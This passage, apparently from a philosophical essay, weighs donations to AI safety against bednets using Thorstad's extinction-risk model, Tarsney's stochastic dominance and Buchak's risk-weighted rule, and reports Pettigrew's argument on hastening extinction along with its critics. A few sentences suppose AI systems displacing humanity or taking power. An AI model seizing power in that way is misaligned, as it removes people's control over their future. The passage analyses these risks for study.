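Someone who ignores small probabilities might therefore leave out space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen calls the resulting objection the Small Future Argument. According to this argument, once we ignore the unlikely futures that contain astronomical numbers of people, the expected number of future people is too small for the far future to determine what we should do.

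She replies that the donor doesn't need an astronomical number of future people. If the gift has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe, it matches bednets when the existence of 25 billion future people depends on averting it. If humanity stays on Earth with a constant population of 11 billion, an expected lifespan of 265 years for humanity is enough. At a life expectancy of about 73 years, that population has 150 million births a year, so 25 billion births take about 165 years. The other hundred years account for the century in which the catastrophe might happen.

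This is a good reply, because most people expect humanity to last much longer than 265 years. In their podcast episode *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert mention Greaves and MacAskill's point that humanity would have over 200,000 years left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species. At 150 million births a year, that is about 30 trillion people. The donor's gift would then save 3,000 lives in expectation, even if nobody left Earth.

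But the reply assumes that the donor has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference. By Tarsney's estimate of what money can achieve, $10,000 would have a chance of only 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and she would need more than 10¹⁶ future people, which would take over 80 million years on Earth. Even a longer future doesn't help her if her decision rule ignores such small chances.

### The same risk in every century

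People who think extinction is a serious danger may have less reason to expect a long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if the risk is high, reducing it is worth less than people suppose. He uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same probability of extinction, q, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, v.

1. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − q)ⁿ. The expected value of the whole future is therefore v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − q)/q.
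2. Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by fq.
3. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − q)/q for everything that may follow. Together these make v/q.
4. The expected gain is fq × v/q, which is fv.

Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, and removing half of it is worth half a century, however high the risk q is. A higher q means there is more risk to remove, but it also makes humanity less likely to last for long afterwards, and these two effects cancel out.

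A century with 11 billion people at a time contains about 15 billion births. If AI were the only danger, a $1 billion programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would be worth 1 percent of a century, or about 150 million lives. The donor's share would be about 1,500 lives, whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. That is still 600 times as many as bednets would save. Under this model, a tiny reduction in the risk can't be worth trillions of lives, because removing the whole risk is worth only 15 billion.

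The donor does less good if other dangers are much greater than AI, because they may kill the people she hopes to save. Vanderbilt University's article on Thorstad's work, *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), cites estimates of a one-in-six risk of an existential catastrophe this century and a one-in-two risk of the collapse of civilisation. The table shows what her one-in-ten-billion chance is worth if later centuries are about that dangerous, or much safer, counting only people born after this century.

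| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected number of later centuries | People born in them | Value of the donor's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 15 billion | 1.5 lives |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 76 billion | 7.6 lives |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.5 trillion | 150 lives |
| 1 in 6,600 | about 6,600 | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 lives |

Bednets save more lives than AI safety if the risk in later centuries is above about 38 percent. If the risk is one in six, AI safety is about three times as good as bednets, but a modest change in the estimate of what money achieves would reverse that. To get the 10¹⁴ future lives assumed earlier without leaving Earth, the risk has to fall to about one in 6,600 per century. If it is one in six today, it has to fall by a factor of 1,100.

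Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the idea that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. He thinks this hypothesis is the best way to combine pessimism about the present with the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but that the evidence for it is weak. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, he says that he doesn't believe existential risk is very high, and that preventing malaria may turn out to be worth more once we question longtermists' assumptions about that risk. In the paper, he concludes more moderately that reducing existential risk "may yet be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so".

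*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that a constant risk could be much lower than the usual estimates. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. At Stern's rate humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and at a tenth of that rate it lasts 10,000. If the two rates are equally credible, the average is 5,500 years, which gives the donor's gift a value of about 80 lives. Low estimates of the risk affect the average more because they imply longer futures. Tarsney's results depend on his lowest values of r for the same reason.

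So the donor doesn't have to be confident that the time of perils hypothesis is true. If it would mean a future of 10¹⁴ people, a one in 4,000 chance that it is true alone gives an expected 25 billion people. Buffon would not have ignored a chance that large. The reply to Thorstad also quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. That seems right, although "very low" could include probabilities well above one in 4,000.

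Hypotheses less likely than this can still dominate an expected-value calculation. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that the future will contain 10²⁴ people. That possibility contributes 10¹⁹ expected lives, 100,000 times as many as a certain future of 10¹⁴ people. But if her decision rule trims the best 0.01 percent of outcomes, it excludes this possibility and leaves the shorter futures that Kosonen's reply relies on.

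### Whether AI makes the danger temporary

The value of surviving this century depends on the risk in later centuries, not this one. High AI risk now therefore weakens the donor's case only if it suggests that the danger will continue. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction this century, and all other dangers together have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in each century. Suppose also that a $1 billion programme would remove 1 percent of this century's AI risk.

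| AI risk after this century | Expected number of later centuries | People born in them | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears | about 1,000 | 15 trillion | 15 billion lives |
| It stays at 10 percent per century | about 9 | 135 billion | 135 million lives |

AI may be a temporary danger. If the main problem is that people may build systems more capable than themselves before they know how to control them, they might need to solve it only once. Systems that people can control could then help control their successors, and might also help prevent pandemics and wars. In that case, surviving AI would lower other risks too, unlike surviving an asteroid.

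But a method that works for one generation of AI systems might fail for a more capable one. If each generation brings its own chance of disaster, humanity faces a series of dangers. AI systems that stay under human control could also make it easier to build new weapons. Tarsney points out that hardly anyone a hundred years ago could have imagined today's most worrying risks, so new technologies may go on creating dangers as fast as we deal with the old ones. He also doubts that spreading to other planets would help much. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it would offer little protection against superintelligent AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war, which are probably much greater dangers.

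These considerations don't justify confidence that the risk will fall a thousandfold and stay low for hundreds of thousands of years. Thorstad is right that this is an extraordinary assumption. Still, it is hard to justify giving it a probability below 1 in 4,000.

An AI catastrophe might also be harder to reverse than other kinds of extinction. If an asteroid killed everyone, another intelligent species might eventually evolve on Earth, which in Tarsney's model would cancel the benefit of having saved humanity. AI systems that had displaced humans might prevent any such species from replacing them, in which case averting an AI takeover would make a more lasting difference than averting an asteroid strike. But if those AI systems had good lives, a valuable civilisation would already exist, and less would be lost.

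AI could also cause lasting changes other than extinction. Tarsney's model applies to any improvement that persists, including better political institutions or moral values. He suspects that such improvements usually last for less time than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. Institutions established with the help of very capable AI might be an exception. A government that used AI systems as soldiers and police would need less cooperation from its citizens, and could give each new system the same goals as the last. Influencing such a government at the start might affect the world for as long as preventing extinction would. This is speculative, and a cruel government could become as permanent as a good one.

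### Which long shots does stochastic dominance require?

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) also proposes a way to distinguish reasonable long shots from Pascal's mugging without choosing a probability threshold. The paper suggests that a choice is rational as long as no available alternative stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some.

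The rule seems far too permissive. Suppose you can save 1,000 people with probability 0.5 or ten people with probability 0.51. The first option doesn't dominate the second, because it is slightly less likely to save at least ten people. The rule would therefore let you choose either.

It becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value of the world and are uncertain how much value the rest of the world contains. Suppose you can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death.

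1. Pick any level of total value, x. If the gamble succeeds, it lifts the world to x whenever the rest of the world falls short of x by two lives or less.
2. If it fails, it drops the world below x whenever the rest of the world exceeds x by less than one life.
3. Success and failure are equally likely, but success helps over a range twice as wide. So the gamble makes reaching x more likely, unless totals just above x are at least twice as probable as totals just below it.
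4. Someone who is uncertain by billions of lives has no reason to think neighbouring totals differ that much in probability. For her, the gamble is better at every level, so she must take it.

The argument works if the probabilities of extreme totals fall off no faster than exponentially. Tarsney thinks they meet this condition, because nobody knows how big the universe is, how many beings live in it or whether their lives are good. A person's overall probabilities will meet it if she has even some credence in a theory that makes extreme totals fairly likely.

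Background uncertainty has less effect on gambles that depend on a tiny chance of a huge prize. Tarsney calculates an example for someone who is 95 percent sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within 500 lives of her best guess. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of costing one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble has positive expected value when the chance of winning is above 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing above about 25.2 percent. If the prize is 2,000 lives, those thresholds are 0.025 percent and 0.3 percent, so she must take the gamble only when the chance of winning is more than twelve times what positive expected value requires.

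We can calculate roughly how much background uncertainty the donor needs for the AI safety gift to dominate bednets. Suppose that, for low totals, the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every S lives further down. Bednets lift the world to a given level x if the rest of the world falls short of x by no more than 2.5 lives. The AI safety gift has only a one in ten billion chance of working, but if it works, it makes up almost any shortfall. The total probability of falling short by any amount is at least S times the probability of falling short by one life. So the gift dominates bednets if 10⁻¹⁰ × S is greater than 2.5, which means S must be more than 25 billion lives.

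Tarsney considers a billion lives a conservative lower bound for the spread of our uncertainty and thinks the true figure should be much larger. About a hundred billion people have lived, and if the donor is unsure whether their lives were good on the whole, her uncertainty about the past alone could exceed 25 billion lives. She would then have to give to AI safety instead of buying bednets, even though her chance of averting a catastrophe is far below the thresholds that Buffon, Condorcet and the regulators used.

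The same calculation gives weaker support to the spending in Tarsney's model of the far future. The $1 million would either save about 333 lives through public health or, if spent on reducing extinction risk, have a 2 × 10⁻²⁰ chance of achieving the outcome that provides most of that option's expected value. That outcome alone makes reducing extinction risk compulsory only if S exceeds 10²² lives. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty is probably great enough to require reducing extinction risk in cases like this, but he describes them as borderline. With a probability of 10⁻³⁰, he thinks it more plausible that we may choose the safer option.

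This proposal avoids the main problem with probability thresholds, because dividing an outcome into smaller pieces doesn't change how likely an option is to reach each level of value. It also takes account of what one gives up, so a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe may be worth $10,000 but not $10 million. But the rule permits fanatical choices without requiring them, so Pascal may either keep his ten livres or hand them over.

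As in Wilkinson's Indus Valley case, the donor's obligations would depend on her ignorance of things unrelated to her choice. Tarsney admits that this looks implausible at first. He is less troubled that the rule may require gambles with a chance of success below one in a billion, because he thinks the argument for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about particular long shots. A harder problem is that if the universe is infinite, it is unclear how to compare totals, though this is at least as much of a problem for expected value.

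Dominance also matters to people who don't accept it as a complete theory. Ordinary tail discounting never ranks a dominated option higher, so a donor who uses it and has enough background uncertainty must prefer AI safety to bednets. Under baseline tail discounting, where the background cancels out, she can still ignore her one-in-ten-billion chance, but then she chooses an option that is less likely to reach any given level of total value.

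## Risk-weighted expected utility and the possibility of a miserable future

People often want to prevent extinction because they fear the worst rather than because they hope for a vast future. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rule developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows for this attitude by giving worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities would. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, the rule can nearly double the value of reducing AI risk. But if humanity might survive in misery, the same caution can count against helping it survive.

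### How the rule works

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives the example of a student choosing between law school and music school. Success as a musician has a utility of 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0. The student has a 99 percent chance of succeeding in law and a 10 percent chance of succeeding in music. Law school has an expected utility of 0.99 and music school 1, so expected utility theory recommends music. Buchak thinks it is just as reasonable to choose law. No argument shows that a chance of a wonderful life is better than near-certainty of a decent one, or the reverse.

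Her rule ranks an option's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and values the option at

REU(X) = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xₖ)) · (u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁))

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. One starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the option is certain to be at least that good. For each step up the ranking, one then adds the improvement in utility, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, and it takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that might not happen count for less than they would under expected utility, and the person is risk-averse.

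With r(p) = p², law school is worth 0.99² × 1, or 0.98, and music school is worth 0.1² × 10, or 0.1. Law school would be the better choice even if success as a musician had a utility of 90.

Somebody with this risk function, which squares probabilities, values a coin toss for 100 or nothing at 25, because she gives the worse half of the possible outcomes three times the weight of the better half. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024), Buchak considers five times the weight close to the limit of what is reasonable, so squaring probabilities is cautious but not extreme.

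Buchak's student can be cautious even if every gain matters equally, whereas a cap on utility makes people avoid gambles because further gains matter less to them. The Allais paradox illustrates the difference. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's rule allows both. It therefore violates the Independence axiom, as tail discounting does, so its followers also have to worry about money pumps.

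This kind of caution does not rule out fanaticism if utility is unbounded. Suppose r(p) = p² and Pascal thinks there is a one in 10¹⁵ chance that the mugger will keep his promise. He would value an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days at far less than a second of happiness, but he would pay if the mugger promised 10³³ days.

### If extinction is the worst outcome

Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, survival has a utility of 10, and humanity survives with probability p. The expected utility is 10p, and with r(p) = p² the risk-weighted expected utility is 10p². Now suppose someone raises the chance of survival by a small amount, d.

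1. Expected utility rises by 10d.
2. Risk-weighted expected utility rises by 10(p + d)² − 10p², which is 20pd + 10d².
3. If d is small, the last term hardly matters, so the gain is about 2p times the gain in expected utility.

A sure benefit keeps its full value, because it adds the same amount to every outcome, including the worst. If the donor is certain to save 2.5 lives by spending her $10,000 on bednets, those lives still count as 2.5. The table shows what her one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe is worth if 10¹⁴ future lives depend on averting it.

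| Chance that humanity survives | Multiplier (2p) | Value of the AI safety gift |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2.0 | about 20,000 lives |
| 90% | 1.8 | 18,000 lives |
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 lives |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4,000 lives |

Risk aversion gives AI safety the largest multiplier when extinction seems unlikely, though there is then less danger to remove. People who expect humanity to survive see extinction as the bad outcome that a cautious person insures against. For someone who thinks humanity is probably doomed, survival is a long shot, like the music career, and caution favours the sure benefit.

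Pettigrew (2022) reports in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that Buchak reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 lecture. She argued that a fixed sum should go first to averting extinction, then to improving the health of people alive now, and only then to making a wonderful long-term future more likely, an order that gives priority to the worse outcomes.

Attitudes to risk matter more here than in most decisions. Buchak points out that over a long series of similar gambles, the good and bad results mostly average out, so cautious and bold people will usually choose alike. Extinction doesn't allow for this averaging because it can happen to humanity only once. The outcomes also differ greatly in value, which is the other condition under which she expects attitudes to risk to change people's choices.

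### Pettigrew's reversal

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew doubts that extinction is the worst outcome. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022), he argues that a cautious person who accepts the usual case for reducing extinction risk should draw the opposite conclusion. The argument goes like this:

1. Humanity might survive for a very long time in misery, perhaps because a small group has enslaved almost everyone. That would be much worse than extinction.
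2. Work that makes survival more likely also makes a long miserable future more likely, even if it raises the chance of a happy one by more.
3. The morally right choice is the one with the highest risk-weighted expected utility, where the utilities measure how good each outcome is and the risk function is the chooser's own.
4. For somebody who is moderately risk-averse, the extra chance of misery outweighs the extra chance of happiness.
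5. So such a person should not try to make extinction less likely, and would do better to make it more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a miserable future has a utility of −10 and a probability of 24 percent, extinction has a utility of 0 and a probability of 40 percent, and a happy future has a utility of 10 and a probability of 36 percent. A programme lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which raises the chance of the happy future by 0.6 percentage points and the chance of the miserable one by 0.4.

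| | Miserable | Extinction | Happy | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 24% | 40% | 36% | 1.20 | −2.928 |
| With the programme | 24.4% | 39% | 36.6% | 1.22 | −2.945 |

The risk-weighted value without the programme is −10 + 0.76² × 10 + 0.36² × 10, because there is a 76 percent chance of doing at least as well as extinction and a 36 percent chance of a happy future. The programme raises the chance of a happy future, which adds about 0.044, but lowers the chance of avoiding misery, which subtracts about 0.061. Risk-weighted value therefore falls by about 0.017, although expected utility rises by 0.02.

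The programme would break even if about 68 percent of the futures it made possible were happy, instead of 60 percent. In general, if misery is as bad as happiness is good, a small reduction in extinction risk is worthwhile for this person only if it adds more than (1 − m)/h happy futures for each miserable one, where m and h are the probabilities of a miserable and a happy future. Under expected utility theory, it only has to add more than one happy future for each miserable one. The next table assumes that the added chance of survival is split between happy and miserable futures in the same ratio as before.

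| Happy | Extinction | Miserable | Happy futures needed per miserable one | Happy futures per miserable one | Worth reducing extinction risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 1.5 | No |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.6 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 10% | 86% | 4% | 9.6 | 2.5 | No |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | 1.1 | 17 | Yes |

When a happy future is 2.5 times as likely as a miserable one, risk-weighted expected utility may or may not support reducing AI risk. The result depends on how likely the happy future is, because squaring a low probability shrinks it by a larger proportion than squaring a high one.

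### How much the reversal depends on an unlikely utopia

Pettigrew's own model has four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years for ten billion people | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
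| A billion miserable years for ten billion people | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew supposes that a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, the same reduction that Greaves and MacAskill estimate for the $1 billion safety programme, and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The donation raises expected value by about a billion happy years, but with r(p) = p² it lowers risk-weighted value by about 18 million. He finds the same reversal for r(p) = p^1.5, which represents a fairly ordinary level of caution. Someone with this risk function would rather see 35 new species of bird for certain than toss a coin for 100 or none.

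Pettigrew also shows that changing the probability of extinction does not change the verdict. But the probability of the long happy future matters a great deal. Squaring turns one in 100,000 into one in ten billion, so the best future gets almost no weight. If its probability were above about one in 3,300, and the miserable future stayed at one in ten million, a person who squares probabilities would favour reducing extinction risk after all. If the happy future instead stayed a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, as he assumes, she would favour it once the happy future had more than about a 1 percent chance.

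So the reversal mainly threatens people whose case for AI safety rests on a small chance of an enormous future. Someone who thinks survival would probably go well can accept a real risk of misery and still benefit from the multiplier. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, and 5 percent of the futures in which humanity survives are as bad as the rest are good. The donor's gift then has an expected value of 9,000 lives, but a risk-weighted value of about 17,000 with r(p) = p².

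The result also depends on the values assigned to the futures. Pettigrew considers whether art, science and other achievements make a happy future better without making a miserable one any worse. If they tripled the value of the long happy future, someone with r(p) = p^1.5 would again favour survival. With r(p) = p^1.6, even an eightfold increase would not be enough. He is less persuaded that humanity's existence is good in itself, since he thinks we value people for what they might do, and in the miserable future they never do it. Nor does he think it helps to count animals or artificial minds, because they could suffer as well as flourish.

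The uncertainty about the rest of the universe that Tarsney relies on can also make Buchak's rule favour the programme. The rule never prefers a stochastically dominated option to the one that dominates it. In the three-outcome example, suppose the value of everything outside humanity's control is also uncertain, and the probability of each possible value falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 25 units of utility between it and the best guess. The programme then stochastically dominates doing nothing, so the cautious person must support it. This result requires uncertainty on a scale of two and a half times the value of a happy human future.

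Pettigrew does not ask anybody to act on his conclusion. He says that many people will treat it as a reason to reject one of the premises, and that he doesn't know which response is right. Premise 3 is an obvious one to reject. Buchak's rule appeals largely because it fits how cautious people choose, and very few cautious people would want to end a world that will probably be fine in order to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of lasting misery. That may be because they don't accept Pettigrew's way of adding up pleasure and pain, but even so, ordinary caution doesn't support the rule in this case.

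### Being cautious on other people's behalf

Buchak and Pettigrew both argue that even someone who isn't risk-averse shouldn't ignore this, because her choice affects other people and she has no right to impose her own tolerance for risk on them.

Mogensen (2022), in the working-paper version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, recounts an example of Buchak's. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you don't know which. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him with moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know that he would want to take the chance. Her principle is that if you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would.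 We know nothing about the risk attitudes of people living centuries from now, so she concludes that decisions which mainly affect them should be very cautious. She applies this to climate policy, where it favours costly precautions against even a fairly small risk of disaster.

Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together. Their leader must decide whether to go on to the summit and risk a fall that would badly injure them all. She can't consult the others, but she knows that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that the attitudes of more cautious people deserve extra weight.

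Pettigrew finds Buchak's principle too strict. It would forbid taking a risk for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that he would object. Pettigrew also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are too cautious to accept them, and that it is not wrong to choose the riskier destination for a holiday with a cautious friend if the worst that can happen is a good holiday. He therefore restricts the principle to choices that might harm people, and replaces the most cautious attitude to risk with a weighted average of everyone's attitudes, giving cautious people more weight. Since studies suggest that most people are risk-averse, he expects the average for future populations to be risk-averse too. If that average is cautious enough, even a donor who is willing to take risks should use a risk function that produces the reversal.

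Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, see little reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk. If such an attitude is only a judgement about how to pursue one's goals, as Buchak believes, then we can't learn from it what is good for the person who holds it. A legal guardian or an elected representative might still have to follow it, but a donor has neither role. They also think a better explanation of the hiking case is that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious he is, which Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid.

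Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation is simpler, but it doesn't help the donor much, because future people can't consent to the risk of a miserable life either. They claim only that a duty to avoid such risks would account for our intuitions better than Pettigrew's principle does, not that there is such a duty.

### Respect for individuals and concern for the total

Mogensen objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk even when we know exactly what they are. In the working paper, he imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both square probabilities. They can each have a welfare of 5, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0.

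- Each of them values the coin toss at 0.5² × 11, or 2.75, so both would rather have 5 for certain.
- The total is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so anyone who maximises the total will toss the coin.

Pettigrew combines everyone's risk functions into one and applies it to the total. Here that means tossing the coin, against the wishes of the only two people it affects. Mogensen thinks that if we use a cautious risk function out of respect for people's caution, we should first work out how good each option is for each person, by that person's own standards, and then combine the results.

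Pettigrew had already discussed a similar case, and replied that every plausible rule for maximising total welfare, including expected utility, sometimes overrides what everybody wants. He is right, and bounded utility conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto in the same way. But his reply doesn't answer Mogensen's objection, which is that we can't override people and give respect for their attitudes as our reason. That objection leaves open whether overriding them is sometimes justified on other grounds.

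In a later reply, which Mogensen discusses in the published paper, Pettigrew says that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people we affect, not the decision we make with it. Morality determines how good the outcomes are and the evidence determines how likely they are, so only the risk function is left open for other people to have a say in. Mogensen answers that someone who cares only about producing good outcomes has no reason to give them that say. If several risk functions are equally acceptable ways of pursuing the good, she may use whichever she likes. A duty to consult other people has to come from some ideal of respect, and it would be odd for that ideal to cover the risk function but not the decision.

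This is a serious problem for Pettigrew, because he aims his argument at people who want to maximise total welfare, and they can consistently decline to adopt other people's caution.

### People who may never exist

Respect for individuals is also hard to apply when a decision affects who will exist. How good a gamble is for Afryea depends on how well off she is in every outcome. Mogensen argues that if she never exists in some outcomes, she has no level of welfare in them, so the gamble has no defined value for her. This applies to nearly everyone in the far future, since they would never be born if humanity went extinct.

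He considers three ways around this:

- We could count only people who are certain to exist whatever happens. That seems reasonable to him, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the far future.
- We could say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, since someone who doesn't exist has no level of welfare, just as she has no height.
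- We could work out how good an option is for each possible population, on the assumption that it exists, and then apply Buchak's rule to those results.

He shows that the last method can rank a better option lower. Suppose there are three equally likely states. In one, Afryea has a welfare of 4 and Csaba has 0. In another, Afryea has 10 and both Beom-seok and Csaba have 0. In the third, Afryea has 0, Beom-seok has 10 and Csaba doesn't exist. If everybody squares probabilities, the method values this at 6.67. Now let Csaba exist in the third state with a welfare of 1, a life worth living, and change nothing else. The value falls to 4.56 because the second and third states now contain the same three people, so the method treats them as one gamble and penalises each person's uncertainty within it.

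Another difficulty, raised by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, is that our choices can affect how cautious future people are. They imagine someone who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life, and would grow up bold. Whichever child she has is the only person affected, and by that child's standards she should have had the other, because a cautious person would choose the certain satisfactory life and a bold person would choose the gamble.

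If we judge each option by the risk attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it, we can end up favoring an option that gives them worse prospects. Suppose a couple will have a child with an even chance of a happy or unhappy life wherever they live. The child would grow up cautious in the suburbs and bold in the city, where either life would be slightly worse. A bold person rates such a gamble more highly than a cautious person does, so this method can favor the city.

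Pettigrew says we should reject a risky option if we would reject it on behalf of each possible population separately. This would avoid the problem if every possible population were cautious enough, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that they all would be. Attitudes to risk a million years from now are surely harder to predict than Pettigrew's appeal to present-day studies suggests.

Together, these replies greatly weaken the claim that everybody must be cautious on behalf of future people. They don't answer the argument as it applies to someone who is herself risk-averse. She still has to decide whether a higher chance of survival is worth a higher risk of a miserable future.

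### Making the future better instead of shorter

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that even she need not favour extinction, because she can try directly to make a miserable future less likely. The table below uses the three-outcome example again to show the value of moving one percentage point of probability from one future to another.

| One percentage point moves | Change in expected utility | Change in risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² |
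|---|---|---|
| From miserable to happy | +0.20 | +0.23 |
| From miserable to extinction | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| From extinction to happy | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| From extinction to happy and miserable, 3 to 2 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to lower the chance of a miserable future by raising the chance of a happy or even a middling one than by raising the chance of extinction by the same amount. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. This work would also help people and animals alive now, so it is worth something even if its long-term effects never appear.

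A defender of the reversal could answer that such threats keep coming back, while extinction ends them for good. But in Pettigrew's model, the charity that hastens extinction does so peacefully and painlessly, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that anyone could do that. Too many people want children for humanity to die out voluntarily. The other routes they mention, such as war, climate change and reckless AI development, might leave survivors in a much worse world, so using them to avoid a miserable future could easily cause one. Advanced AI, for instance, might take power from humanity without killing everyone.

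They also find that a cautious person can prefer extinction now to extinction later, even if waiting might let her end life on a second planet whose future she considers worse than extinction. Suppose Earth and one other planet are inhabited. There is a 70 percent chance that both civilisations become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30 percent chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², one planet's future is worth −2, so she would rather it ended. If she ends life on Earth now and leaves the other planet alone, the result is worth −2. If she waits, there is an even chance that a new technology will let her end life on both planets; otherwise, she ends life on Earth alone. Waiting is worth −15.5. The chance of ending life on both planets adds an outcome worth 0, between the best and the worst. This cuts the weight on the best outcome by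 three-quarters, but the weight on the worst by less than half.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good reason to abandon Buchak's rule. It resembles the tail discounter's refusal of a free safety test, and it is hard to see how avoiding a useful ability could count as caution.

Most people who work on reducing extinction risk also hope to improve the future, and Pettigrew considers what happens if they succeed. He assumes both charities can do this, so the one hastening extinction also improves whatever future remains. With r(p) = p^1.5, roughly doubling the odds of a long happy future against a miserable one is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice. With r(p) = p^1.7, the odds have to improve about tenfold, and with r(p) = p², even an eighteenfold improvement isn't enough.

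Those figures apply to choosing which charity to support. A safety programme that improves the future can achieve less and still be better than doing nothing. In Pettigrew's model, a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 raises the chance of the long miserable future by about one in a trillion. With r(p) = p², the programme becomes worthwhile if it also cancels nearly all of that increase, which would take a cut of about one part in 110,000 in the chance of a miserable future. By comparison, the programme is already assumed to cut the chance of extinction by one part in 1,000.

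Whether AI safety work passes this test depends on the kind of work. Pettigrew warns in his earlier paper that safety researchers who imagine the most devastating uses of AI, so that they can guard against them, may show other people how to carry them out. Methods for keeping AI under human control could prevent extinction but leave a small group in charge of the AI, and in his miserable future a small group has enslaved everyone else. A cautious donor therefore has a reason to prefer projects that make AI harder to misuse, or harder for a few people to monopolise, over projects that only make survival more likely. Her risk aversion gives her no reason to withhold her $10,000 from a project that reduces these dangers as well as the risk of extinction.

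## Aversion to making no difference and to unknown probabilities

Buchak's rule makes people cautious about how the world turns out. Many donors are cautious about something else. They don't want to give away $10,000 and achieve nothing, or they distrust a probability that nobody can measure. People call all of these attitudes risk aversion, but they lead to different conclusions about AI safety:

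- Someone who wants to avoid the worst states of the world gives extra weight to outcomes such as extinction, whoever might cause or prevent them.
- Someone with difference-making risk aversion wants to avoid having achieved nothing or done harm. She may prefer a 99 percent chance of saving ten people to a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200, although the second option saves more people in expectation.
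- Someone with ambiguity aversion prefers known probabilities. Offered $100 for drawing a red ball, she would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 balls in unknown proportions. She would make the same choice if the prize were for a black ball.

### Rethink Priorities' comparison

Laura Duffy modelled all three attitudes in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. She compared seven kinds of project. Two are in global health: bednets, and lobbying for road safety laws in developing countries, which has about a 24 percent chance of success. Three are for animals: campaigns against keeping hens in cages, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in the shrimp's water.

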